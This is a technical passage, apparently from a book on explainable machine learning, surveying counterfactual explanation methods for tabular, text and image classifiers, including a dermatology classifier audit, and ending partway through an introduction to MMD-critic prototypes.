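Many algorithms change more features than necessary, but the extra changes can be removed afterwards. *xai-cola* (Zhu and You, 2026) presents software that does this for counterfactuals from any source. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants, to estimate how much each changed feature contributes to the difference in the prediction. It then keeps the changes that contribute most, up to a maximum the user sets, and returns the other features to their original values.

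Zhu and You tested the software on two tables, one about credit and one about criminal reoffending, with four generators and two kinds of model. It removed between 8% and 45% of the changes, but less than 15% in nine of the twelve combinations, so a list of ten changes would usually still have had about nine.

For the bank with 200 equal weights, cleaning up would not shorten the list, because each of the 200 small changes is necessary as long as the others keep their size. To get a shorter list, an algorithm has to make some changes larger while it removes others.

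Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026), in *FlowCF*, train a pair of neural networks to do both. The first network learns from pairs of real rows. Each pair consists of a row with the unwanted prediction and one of its ten nearest neighbours with the desired prediction, and the network learns how to get from one to the other. At this stage it changes every feature. The second network then assigns each feature a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, and the counterfactual becomes

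$$x' = (1-g)\odot x + g\odot F(x)$$

where $x$ is the original row, $F(x)$ is the first network's proposal, and $\odot$ means that the multiplication happens feature by feature. A gate of 0 keeps the original value, and a gate of 1 accepts the proposed one. Training penalises every open gate, but it also penalises counterfactuals that no longer get the desired prediction, so the gates that matter stay open. Finally, the first network trains again with the gates fixed, so that it can adjust the remaining changes to one another. When the method explains a new case, it rounds every gate to 0 or 1, and a feature with a closed gate keeps its value exactly.

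In tests on six tables, FlowCF changed 29% of the numerical features on average, while DiCE, the best of six other methods, changed 89%. In MAGIC, a table of ten measurements of particle showers, FlowCF changed about two measurements, while every other method changed nearly all ten.

The result looks less impressive once categorical features are included. In Adult, a census table with four numerical and eight categorical features, FlowCF changed one numerical feature but almost four categorical ones, on average. DiCE changed about three numerical features and hardly ever a categorical one, so it changed fewer features overall. In the other five tables, FlowCF changed fewer. FlowCF also produced invalid counterfactuals more often. For the credit default table, only 84% of its counterfactuals were valid, compared with all of DiCE's. None of the six tables has more than 23 features, so the test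 gives little evidence of how well FlowCF would work with 200.

DiCE changed about two features per case in Ignatiev and colleagues' experiment and almost every numeric feature in Panagiotou and Ntoutsi's. The two experiments used different tables, models and DiCE settings. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi used a version of DiCE that follows the model's gradients, which indicate how to adjust every feature at once. The version that samples random changes doesn't tend to change every feature. Someone who knows only that a bank uses DiCE therefore can't tell whether to expect two changes or twenty.

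### Starting from a real row

An algorithm could avoid inventing values by looking for a real person who got the desired prediction and differs from the applicant in only one or two features. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, checked how often such people exist. In their example, a drink-driving app like the one Warren and colleagues tested tells an 80 kg man that he is over the limit after drinking 6 units in an hour on an empty stomach. A helpful comparison would be the same man drinking the same amount over an hour and a half, which would put him under the limit. The data might contain only a woman who was under the limit after drinking 6.5 units over three hours on a full stomach, and she differs from him in four ways.

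Keane and Smyth compared pairs of rows from different classes in 20 well-known tables and counted the features in which each pair differed. In 19 of the tables, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features. In most of them, almost every pair differed in at least five. Even in the iris table, which has only four features, 91% of the pairs differed in all four.

The count is strict because it treats incomes of 30,000 and 30,001 as different. It is also a count of pairs, but an applicant needs only one suitable partner among thousands of rows. Keane and Smyth therefore also measured how many rows have at least one such partner if values within 1% or 2% of each other count as equal. The average across five tables was about 11%, so most people would still get no explanation.

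Keane and Smyth base their limit of two features on research into how people learn categories, which found that people prefer unfamiliar items to differ in a single feature. Other researchers base the limit on working memory, which would allow five to nine features. Keane and Smyth acknowledge that nobody had tested whether people prefer short counterfactuals in explanations of AI systems.

When somebody has no good pair, their solution is to change the columns that differ in a similar person's good pair. Suppose Anna was refused, and Ben is the most similar refused person who has a good partner. Ben's partner was approved and differs from him only in debt and years employed. The method copies the partner's values for those two columns into Anna's row, leaves everything else as it is and runs the model on the new row. If the prediction is still a refusal, the method tries the values of other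 approved people nearby until the prediction changes or there is nobody left to try. In the five tables, copying from the partner raised the share of rows with a good counterfactual from 11% to just over 40%, and also trying the neighbours raised it to almost 94%.

The new row combines values from two people, so unlike a real row, it isn't guaranteed to be realistic. *NICE* (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations; Brughmans and Martens, 2021) accepts the same compromise but doesn't limit the number of changes. It first finds the nearest real row for which the model correctly makes the desired prediction. It then copies values from this neighbour into the original row, one at a time, until the prediction changes.

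For example, suppose the two rows have six features and differ in the second, third and fifth. NICE makes three versions of the original, each with one of these values copied from the neighbour. Copying the fifth value brings the prediction closest to changing but doesn't change it, so NICE keeps that value and tries adding the second or the third. Adding the second changes the prediction, and the search stops. The counterfactual differs from the original only in the second and fifth features.

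The search can't fail, because copying every value would produce the neighbour, which has the desired prediction by definition. It is also fast, since if the rows differ in 200 features, NICE tries at most 20,100 of the more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations. But it doesn't always find the shortest list of changes, because it never undoes a change and only considers the neighbour's values.

Brughmans and Martens tested NICE on ten tables, three of which have more than 100 features and so are close to what Molnar had in mind. One describes 307,511 loan applications to the lender Home Credit, one describes patients in intensive care, and the third is clean2, a standard test table. The table below shows the average number of changes when the nearest real row is used unaltered, and when NICE optimises for sparsity or for plausibility. The last column shows how often Keane and Smyth's method found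 a counterfactual.

| Table and model | Features | Nearest real row | NICE, sparse | NICE, plausible | Cases Keane and Smyth's method explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit, random forest | 120 | 36.0 | 3.3 | 21.6 | 26.0% |
| Home Credit, neural network | 120 | 35.6 | 1.8 | 17.0 | 76.5% |
| clean2, random forest | 166 | 138.9 | 17.0 | 98.9 | 0.5% |
| clean2, neural network | 166 | 138.7 | 13.3 | 70.5 | 7.7% |
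| Intensive care, random forest | 184 | 101.1 | 10.4 | 76.0 | 3.1% |
| Intensive care, neural network | 184 | 99.3 | 5.7 | 60.4 | 20.5% |

The Home Credit rows are the best evidence here that counterfactuals can be short even in wide tables. An applicant with 120 columns of data could get a list of two or three changes, which is no longer than the lists for the bank with three columns. In clean2, even the shortest lists have 13 to 17 lines, more than most readers would keep in mind. Home Credit and clean2 differ by only 46 columns, so width can't explain much of the difference in list length.

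Nearest real rows are hard to use in all three tables. Distances also become more alike in many dimensions, so the nearest row may not be much nearer than the rest. When NICE optimizes its mixtures for plausibility, most of the differences come back. In the intensive care table, the plausible version changes 60 to 76 features, while the sparse version changes 6 to 10.

Sparse counterfactuals also transfer less well than the nearest real rows to the other model trained on the same table. In clean2, the neural network gave the desired prediction for 99.8% of the nearest real rows found for the random forest, but for only 20.5% of the sparse counterfactuals. In the Home Credit table the drop was much smaller, from 82.4% to 69.5%. A short list for clean2 therefore mostly shows what would change one particular model's prediction. This is fine if the aim is to explain that model, but it makes the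 list riskier as advice, because banks replace their models.

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in an expanded version of *NICE*, repeated the test on 40 tables with ten algorithms. The sparse version of NICE had the best average rank for sparsity with both kinds of model. An algorithm that finds no valid counterfactual is ranked last, so NICE benefits from always finding one. Brughmans and colleagues argue that this is also an advantage in practice. They describe customs officers who check many suspicious declarations a minute and want to know whether the country, the weight or the product code led to the model's prediction. If some declarations come without an explanation, the officers may wrongly assume that the model's predictions for them are uncertain.

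### Removing evidence from documents and browsing histories

The widest tables in common use represent documents. Each column stands for a word, and each row has a 1 in the columns for words that occur in the document and a 0 everywhere else. Ten thousand columns is not unusual. According to Brughmans and Martens, the first counterfactual method was introduced for this kind of data, although by Molnar's standard the approach should fail there. In 2014, Martens and Provost published a search method called SEDC to explain how models classify documents.

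SEDC looks for a small set of words whose removal would change the model's prediction for a document. Suppose a model has 10,000 word columns and flags web pages about gambling. It adds up the weights of the words on a page, subtracts a threshold, and flags the page if the resulting score is above 0. One page contains 150 different words and scores 1.5. The words with the largest weights on that page are "casino" (0.9), "bet" (0.5) and "odds" (0.4).

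The search removes each of the 150 words in turn and finds that the score falls furthest without "casino", to 0.6. It leaves that word out, tries removing each of the other 149, and picks "bet", which lowers the score to 0.1. Removing "odds" as well lowers it to −0.3, and the model no longer flags the page. The search takes 447 predictions, whereas testing every set of three words would take 551,300. The explanation is one sentence long: without the words "casino", "bet" and "odds", the model would not have flagged this page.

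The counterfactual itself is a row of 147 ones and 9,853 zeros, which nobody could read. But the list of changes is easier to understand than many lists from narrow tables. Every change is from present to absent, so the reader doesn't need to be told the old value, the new value or what would count as high. The column names are also ordinary words. SEDC only removes words, so it can ignore the 9,850 columns that are already 0, and the size of the vocabulary hardly matters.

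The length of the list still depends on the weights. If each of the 150 words contributed 0.02, the page could still score 1.5 above a suitable threshold, but SEDC would have to remove 75 words. If a model simply adds up weights, removing the heaviest words first always gives the shortest list. With other models the search can go wrong. Suppose a model flags any page that contains "casino" or "roulette". If a page contains both, removing either one alone changes nothing, so testing single words doesn't reveal that removing both would work.

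Ramon and colleagues later applied SEDC to behavioural data, where a column might stand for a website and a row for a person. Almost every value is 0 here too, because each person visits only a tiny fraction of all websites. An explanation could be "If you had not visited these three sites, the model would not have predicted that you want to buy a car." The person learns which visits led to the prediction and might delete them from their history. But even a short explanation works only if the person recognises the column names, which they wouldn't if a column were called "Merchant 48213".

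Removing a feature makes no sense in an ordinary table, because every applicant has an age. The tabular version of SEDC instead replaces a value with the column's average or most common category. In Brughmans and Martens's test, it explained every case in the Home Credit table, with an average of 3.7 changes for the random forest and 2.8 for the neural network. Its explanations in the other two wide tables averaged 6 to 12 changes, but for the random forests it found no explanation in 38% of the clean2 cases and 52% of the intensive care cases.

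These failures follow from the method. If SEDC keeps replacing values, it ends up with a row of averages, which the model assigns to one of the two classes. SEDC can always reach that class but may fail to reach the other. If a bank's model would approve the average row, SEDC can explain every refusal, which may be all the bank needs. The average length of SEDC's lists covers only the cases it could explain, which tend to be easier, so it doesn't show that SEDC produces shorter lists than NICE.

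### What the short list leaves out

The gambling explanation, like the one-line list for the loan application with 300 columns, holds only if everything it leaves out stays the same. If the website's owner replaces the three words with "poker", which has a weight of 0.6, the model will flag the page again. The search only removes words, so the explanation also can't include words that were missing from the page. If "helpline" has a weight of −2, for example, adding it would have been enough to avoid the flag.

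In tables, some of the features that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may not matter. Ignatiev and colleagues measured how many of them do matter. Once their solver has found which features to change and their new values, it checks which of the remaining features could take any value without affecting the new prediction. In their small example with three yes-or-no features, changing the second feature to 1 and keeping the first at 1 makes the prediction 1, whatever the value of the third.

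For the XGBoost models, the average explanation had two features to change and eight to keep, and 58% of all features were free to take any value. A bank with such a model could send an applicant a readable letter listing the two changes and the eight conditions. For the neural networks, the average explanation had two features to change and 21 to keep. Only 17% of the features were free, or 22% when the method chose new values further from the decision boundary, so a complete list of conditions would have included most of the features in the row.

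## Counterfactual images and the problem of invisible changes

Tiny pixel changes can make a model classify the beagle from the earlier example as a "basset hound" because there are so many pixel values to change. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 features, three for each pixel.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by a weight and adds up the results. The weights have an average size of 0.01. The classifier answers "basset hound" if the score is above 0 and "beagle" if it isn't. An ordinary image file stores each value in steps of 1/255. If an algorithm moves every value by one step in whichever direction raises the score, the total rise is

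$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the classifier converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, raising the score by 5.9 can raise the probability of "basset hound" from 5% to 95%, even though the new photograph looks the same as the old one to a person.

The algorithm could get the same effect with a visible change, such as recolouring a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, but it would have to move each of the patch's 1,200 values by almost half of the full range. The patched photograph is about 11 times as far from the original in Euclidean distance as the one with the invisible changes, so a search for the closest counterfactual won't return it. In L1 distance, the two are equally far away if all the weights have the same size. If the weights differ, a search by L1 distance changes the pixels with the heaviest weights, wherever they lie, and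 the viewer sees scattered dots. Short lists of changes made counterfactuals readable in wide tables, but they don't make a counterfactual easier to understand when the items are single pixels.

### When a counterfactual is an adversarial example

The altered beagle is an adversarial example, an input that resembles real data but that the model misclassifies. Researchers mostly study such inputs as a security problem. In a well-known case, a classifier mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Wachter and colleagues noted that the same search finds both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, and they called an adversarial example a counterfactual "by a different name".

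Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They argue that the difference is whether the features mean anything to people, as income does and a single pixel value doesn't.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that counterfactuals and adversarial examples can't be the same thing, because one can exist without the other. He imagines a classifier of handwritten digits that never makes a mistake. A search starting from a 3 could still find the most similar image that the classifier calls a 9. That image would be a counterfactual, but it would really show a 9, so nobody could use it to fool the classifier. He defines a counterfactual as the closest input with a different prediction, whether or not that prediction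 is correct. An adversarial example has to be misclassified and near the original, but it needn't be the nearest, since an attack can succeed with a slightly larger change.

The altered beagle meets both definitions. Adversarial examples also exist in tabular data. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has, a claim the bank is unlikely to check.

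Freiesleben also explains why the search so often ends in a mistake when the data points are images. Training images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel combinations. The classifier must still assign every other combination to one of a few classes, and these predictions are unreliable because it has to extrapolate. Real images of different classes lie far apart, so the closest point with a different prediction is much more likely to be a misclassified combination unlike anything in the training data than a real image of the other class. The problem is smaller for tables with few columns, partly because models extrapolate better there and partly because the usual distance measures favour changes to a few features.

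*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) supports the comparison mathematically. It identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derives limits on how much their results can differ.

So the invisible counterfactual correctly describes the classifier's behavior, but it is hard to say what property of the classifier it reveals. Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. One theory that Freiesleben reviews is that they arise because many models are nearly linear, so many tiny changes add up, as in the sum above. Another, by Ilyas and colleagues, is that the classifier has learned faint patterns that help predict the class but that people don't use. If that theory is right, an invisible change may point to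 something the classifier relies on for good reason, and the explanation fails only because people can't interpret it.

### Searching only among realistic images

The usual remedy is to stop the algorithm from changing pixels freely. A generative model is a network trained to produce images that resemble its training data. It turns a short code, perhaps a few hundred numbers, into a picture. If $G$ is the generator, $f$ the classifier and $x$ the original, the search becomes

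$$\arg\min_{z}\ d(x, G(z)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) = y'$$

where $z$ is the code and $y'$ the desired prediction. First, a second network called an encoder finds a code from which the generator can approximately rebuild the original. The algorithm then adjusts the code, generates a picture from it, runs the classifier on the picture and repeats until the prediction changes. Most faint pixel patterns have no code, so the search can't use them. It has to change something that varies between real images, such as the length of a beagle's ears.

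Van Looveren and Klaise proposed a method in 2019 that partly addresses this problem. They train an encoder to compress images into embeddings and a second network to rebuild the images from them. For each class, they average the embeddings of the training images most similar to the original. They call this average a prototype, but unlike the class prototypes shown to people, it is a list of numbers used only in the search. The search still adjusts pixels, but it penalizes candidates whose embeddings are far from the nearest prototype of another class. It also penalizes candidates that the networks rebuild badly, because a bad reconstruction suggests that the candidate doesn't look like the training images.

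Suppose the embedding of a handwritten 6 is (2, 1), the prototype for 5 is (3, 1) and the prototype for 0 is (2, 4). The prototype for 5 is closer, so the search turns the 6 into a 5. Freiesleben reproduces a real example of this change and concludes that the line at the lower left is the most important feature for the classifier in distinguishing a 6 from a 5. A viewer can name that change, but the images have only 784 pixels. Moving the image towards an average 5 could also add features of a 5 that weren't needed to change the classification.

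### StylEx and changes that people can name

A counterfactual image can look real and still change too much at once. If a cat turns into a dog, the viewer can't tell whether the classifier responded to the ears, the pupils or the open mouth. Researchers at Google designed StylEx (*Explaining in Style*, 2021) to change one visible attribute at a time.

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a generator in which single numbers, called style coordinates, often control single attributes of the image. It trains the generator alongside an encoder and a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The encoder and generator are trained to rebuild each training image, and are penalized if the classifier's output for the rebuilt image differs from its output for the original. Without this penalty, the generator could leave out a small detail that matters to the classifier but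 hardly affects how the image looks.

A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that most affect the classifier's output. It takes a set of images that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class, moves each coordinate up and down in every image, and records how the output changes. It selects the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images where that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats this on the rest.

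For a single image, StylEx can show the attributes that affect the output most, each in its own picture with the new output next to it. It can also change several attributes at once. For one leaf, no single attribute was enough to switch the prediction between "healthy" and "sick", but three together were.

The table shows how often changing up to ten attributes reversed the classifier's decision, with a standard generator and with one trained on the classifier's outputs.

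| Classifier | Standard generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Disease in retinal images | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard generator did well with faces, where the attributes are large. The signs of disease in the retinal images are subtle, and the standard generator produced only healthy retinas, so the search could not find those signs. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes was rarely enough to reverse a decision. With 40, StylEx reversed 94% of the decisions, but few viewers would want to look at that many.

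The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute and picked which of two others showed the same one. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. Other participants described each change in one to four words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the attribute that most affected the perceived-age classifier. So people can name these changes, which they couldn't do with pixels. The test didn't measure whether they could predict the classifier's output.

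### A diffusion method, and what realistic images still miss

Many newer methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that these methods focus too much on image quality and on keeping changes small. A counterfactual can look perfectly real and still be adversarial, because a classifier's output also fluctuates accidentally among realistic images. The counterfactual may result from one of these fluctuations and reveal little about how the classifier usually behaves.

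The smallest change may also be hard to understand. If a face is already close to the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", a faint mixture of unrelated adjustments can push it across. Bender and colleagues would rather change the mouth clearly and leave everything else alone. They also want several different counterfactuals for each image, because a classifier may use more than one clue. With most existing methods, the only way to get them is to try a new random start.

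Their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), first trains a copy of the classifier whose output changes more smoothly. It then adds noise to the image, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and calculates which changes to the image would move the copy's output towards the other class. Tracing this calculation back through the diffusion model filters out much of what wouldn't look like a real image. SCE takes a small step in the remaining direction, then restores the original pixels in some regions to confine the change to a few features. It also blocks changes already used in an earlier counterfactual for the same image. The search stops when the original classifier changes its prediction.

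SCE produced two counterfactuals for a photograph that a classifier labelled "blond", one with darker hair and one with a beard. The beard suggests that the classifier partly infers hair colour from gender, which the darker-haired counterfactual alone would not have revealed.

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with three other diffusion methods. To detect adversarial results, they trained a second copy of each classifier and counted how many successful counterfactuals also changed the copy's prediction. This test works because an accidental irregularity in one network is unlikely to appear in the same place in another.

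| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 98.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% |
| Blond hair | 80.4% | 64.1% | 52.3% | 97.8% |
| Smiling, with a misleading copyright tag | 55.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 100.0% |
| The same with another type of network | 54.6% | 15.6% | 10.7% | 63.9% |
| Brightness of a square | 100.0% | 28.4% | 36.7% | 96.1% |
| Benign or malignant tissue | 29.2% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 100.0% |

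The older methods do well when the classifier relies on a smile. They do much worse on tasks with misleading clues, such as a tag in the corner that appears mostly on smiling faces, which is where someone checking a classifier most needs a reliable explanation. ACE's 100% for the squares means little, since it changed the original classifier's prediction in only 3.4% of those cases. The check may also favour SCE, which uses a similar copy in its search. SCE also doesn't always find an answer, succeeding in only 53% of cases for the tissue images, while DiME succeeded in 93%.

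Another test measured whether the counterfactuals help to repair a classifier. A simulated user who knew all the right answers reviewed them, and the program retrained the classifier on the corrections. For the first classifier with the copyright tag, retraining removed about 70% of the errors with SCE, 38% with ACE and less than 10% with the other two methods. For the tissue classifier, SCE removed 22%. A real person could easily miss things the simulated user noticed, so these figures measure how much useful information the images contain rather than how much people would get out of them.

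### An audit of five skin cancer classifiers

Even a visible change in a medical image may need an expert to name it. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore asked dermatologists to describe the changes in counterfactual images. Their paper, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and later in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*.

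DeGrave and colleagues examined five classifiers that judge whether a skin lesion is malignant. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm 2018 is an earlier version of one that later received approval for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition. They tested all five on the narrower task of telling melanomas from harmless lesions that look similar. None performed satisfactorily on 282 images that couldn't have been in any classifier's training data.

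For the audit, they used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and 889 clinical images from ordinary cameras. They trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and kind of image. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. The generator receives an image and a target output for the classifier, such as a risk between 0.9 and 1. It must produce a realistic image for which the classifier gives this output, and be able to turn that image back into approximately the original.

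The generator made two versions of each original, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. The dermatologists compared these two with each other instead of with the original. If a generator slightly blurs every image it produces, both versions are blurred, so the reader doesn't mistake the blur for something the classifier uses.

Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, first rejected images with visible flaws. That left 192 originals, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. For each pair, the dermatologists said which image looked more like a melanoma and then described every difference they noticed. They didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which image it had classified as malignant. After each dermatologist had described 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a menu, but the dermatologists could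 still add new ones. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist spent roughly 24 hours on the task.

Darker pigmentation was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The darker lesion was nearly always in the malignant version, which agrees with how dermatologists judge lesions. The classifiers also responded to the number of colours in a lesion, and some responded to irregular pigment networks or a blue-white veil, both of which dermatologists also use. Other differences had little to do with the lesion.

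| Classifier | Some of the dependences that the audit found |
|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Pinker images look more benign to it |
| ModelDerm 2018 | In dermoscopic images, darker lesions look more benign to it |
| Scanoma | Pinker images look more malignant to it, and skin with prominent grooves more benign |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | It responds to white spots and prominent pores in the lesion |
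| SIIM-ISIC | Darker surrounding skin looks more malignant to it, and it responds to the overall brightness of the image |

All five classifiers tended to treat darker surrounding skin in clinical photographs as a sign of malignancy. The effect was strongest in SIIM-ISIC, whose training data contained only light skin. The counterfactuals can't show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone itself or to poor lighting, because the generator may change both in the same way. DeGrave and colleagues consider either possibility worrying, partly because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

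They checked one of the findings without a generator. They used a simple program to make all 20,260 dermoscopic images pinker, leaving everything else unchanged, and ran the classifiers again. The colour shift lowered DeepDerm's estimate of malignancy and raised Scanoma's, which matched the counterfactuals. The largest average change was 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also retrained some of the generators, and the same attributes differed between the benign and malignant versions.

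The colour check is strong evidence, but only for colour. No program can reliably remove an irregular pigment network without changing anything else, so for most attributes the evidence still comes from the generator and the two readers. The number of pairs in which the dermatologists noted a difference also doesn't measure how much the classifier depends on that difference, because a subtle change can have a large effect on the output and be easy for a reader to miss.

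Still, the results are specific enough to act on. A developer could train Scanoma on images with varied colour balance, and a regulator could ask for tests under different lighting. The audit could also explain individual mistakes. ModelDerm had classified one melanoma as benign, and the counterfactual suggested that it would have classified the lesion as malignant if it had been lighter and redder, with less hair around it. A dermatologist can see that a lighter colour should make a lesion look less like melanoma.

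In effect, the dermatologists wrote the list of changes that a table provides automatically. This took two specialists about 48 hours in total, and the list can only contain changes they noticed and could describe.

### How the generator can distort the explanation

The dermatology audit depends on ten additional neural networks. A common objection to such methods, made by Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, is that they explain one opaque model with another. A viewer can't easily tell whether a change reflects the classifier or what the generator has learned about how images look.

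A counterfactual image can mislead by including a change that doesn't affect the classifier's prediction. Suppose that photographs of malignant lesions often include a ruler, but rulers have no effect on the classifier. The original version of the technique that DeGrave and colleagues used trains its discriminator to compare generated images with real ones that got the same prediction from the classifier. The generator could then add a ruler to its malignant versions because this makes them look more like the real ones. Running the classifier on the result wouldn't reveal the problem, because other changes to the image would still change the prediction.

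DeGrave and colleagues therefore let the discriminator compare generated images with real images of any kind. A malignant version without a ruler now looks as real as one with a ruler, and an unnecessary ruler makes it harder to turn the image back into the original. Training no longer rewards adding one, though this doesn't guarantee that every difference between the images affects the classifier's output. StylEx allows a more direct check because it changes each attribute separately and shows the effect on the output.

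The opposite distortion hides something the classifier uses. The generator that drew only healthy retinas did this, and StylEx avoided it by including the classifier in training. But a generator that produces only realistic images cannot show how a classifier reacts to unrealistic ones. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their audit reveals little about rare features, such as a patch stuck on the skin. SCE's smooth copy similarly ignores accidental dips to show the classifier's broad behaviour, but the real classifier has those dips and may make mistakes because of them.

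Another reply is to let the classifier generate the images itself. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, used an invertible neural network, which can turn its internal features back into the exact image they came from. If $\varphi$ is the network and $w$ the weights of its final linear layer, the counterfactual is

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x) + \alpha w)$$

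The score then changes by exactly $\alpha\, w^{T}w$. If $w^{T}w$ is 4, for example, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 raises the score by 2. The method uses no second model that could add or hide anything. But the classifier has to be invertible from the start, so the method can't explain the skin cancer apps or most other classifiers already in use.

Kelly and colleagues produce counterfactual images without a generator. To explain why a classifier found no tumour in a brain scan, their program finds the most similar scan in which the classifier did find one. The program has already identified which pixels in that second scan were enough for the classifier to find a tumour. It selects a small rectangle in the first scan, by default at the position of those pixels, and moves the values inside it step by step towards the values of those pixels. If the prediction doesn't change, the program tries a larger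 rectangle. A doctor can also choose the position, to test whether changing one part of the brain would be enough to change the prediction.

In their tests, this changed the prediction for 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin images within tight limits on how much the image could change. They compared it with a diffusion method and with *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022), which was developed to explain medical classifiers to people without medical training. By both pixel-based distances, every brain scan from GANterfactual was further from its original than 99% of pairs of real scans are from each other. Its scans were also unusually similar to one another, as if the generator had learned to make the same change to every scan.

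This supports the objection, at least for generators trained with default settings on small medical datasets, but it doesn't show that the alternative is easier to understand. Small distances don't prove that an explanation is good, since adversarial examples have the smallest distances. Confining the change to a rectangle shows the doctor where to look, but the altered pixels needn't resemble a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to expose cases where a medically meaningless change is enough to produce a diagnosis.

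### Do people learn more than from ordinary images?

Sixt and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help people understand a classifier better than simply looking at many real images with its predictions. They created pictures of two abstract animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. Where the legs were hard to judge, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks was also linked to the type of animal, but the colour of the background was not.

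Because the pictures were artificial, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and measure its effect on the classifier. Changing the legs reversed the prediction in 41.7% of cases, colour in 7.1%, block shape in 3.9% and background in 2.6%. The background had no consistent effect in either direction, so its reversals were essentially noise.

In the main experiment, 240 participants judged which attributes mattered to the classifier. One group saw a grid of 50 ordinary pictures, arranged in five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. Another saw counterfactuals from the invertible network, with each row showing one animal gradually changing. A third saw groups of pictures with highlighted regions that represented concepts the network had learned. In an earlier test with 50 people, participants had struggled to find both the colour and the shape bias with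 the grid, so the other explanations had room to do better.

Participants who saw counterfactuals performed about as well overall as those who saw the simpler grid of 50 sorted pictures, although they identified some attributes more accurately. Participants who saw the concepts did worse than those who saw the grid.

The result may not apply to the skin cancer classifiers. The abstract animals vary in only a few ways, but two real photographs of lesions differ in many, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of a pink tint using a sorted grid. The invertible network also changes several attributes at once, and StylEx might have made them easier to separate. But showing that counterfactuals work better under those conditions would require comparing them with a grid, which DeGrave and colleagues didn't include.

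More recent research has mostly measured other things. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025) reports that eye specialists could hardly tell images from a diffusion model apart from real ones. This is good evidence that the images are plausible, but a doctor can learn nothing about the classifier even from a convincing image. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find their images useful for checking a model.

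## Choosing typical images with MMD-critic

In the experiment with the abstract animals, people learned about as much from 50 ordinary pictures as from counterfactuals. But a class in a real dataset can hold thousands of pictures, and a handful picked at random may leave out whole kinds. MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo published in 2016, picks a few typical images as prototypes and then adds criticisms to show what the prototypes miss. Older methods such as k-medoids, which groups the data and returns the most central point of each group, supply only prototypes.

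### Comparing prototypes with the data

The method needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two data points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x,y)=\exp(-\gamma\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$$

Two identical data points have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between points grows. The number γ sets how quickly it falls.

MMD-critic looks for prototypes that are spread out in the same way as the whole dataset. It measures the mismatch with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD². For $n$ data points $x$ and $m$ prototypes $z$, this is

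$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(x_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m}k(z_i,z_j)$$

MMD² is the average similarity among the data points, minus twice the average similarity between data points and prototypes, plus the average similarity among the prototypes. Prototypes that resemble many data points lower MMD², and prototypes that resemble each other raise it, so the method penalizes a set of ten nearly identical beagles.

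Suppose the data are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 6, γ is 1, and the user wants one prototype. The similarity is 0.37 between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2, 0.02 between 0 and 2, and practically 0 between 6 and anything else. Over all 16 pairs, including each number paired with itself, the average is 0.344. The average similarity between 1 and the data is (0.37 + 1 + 0.37 + 0)/4, or 0.434. The prototype's similarity to itself is 1, so

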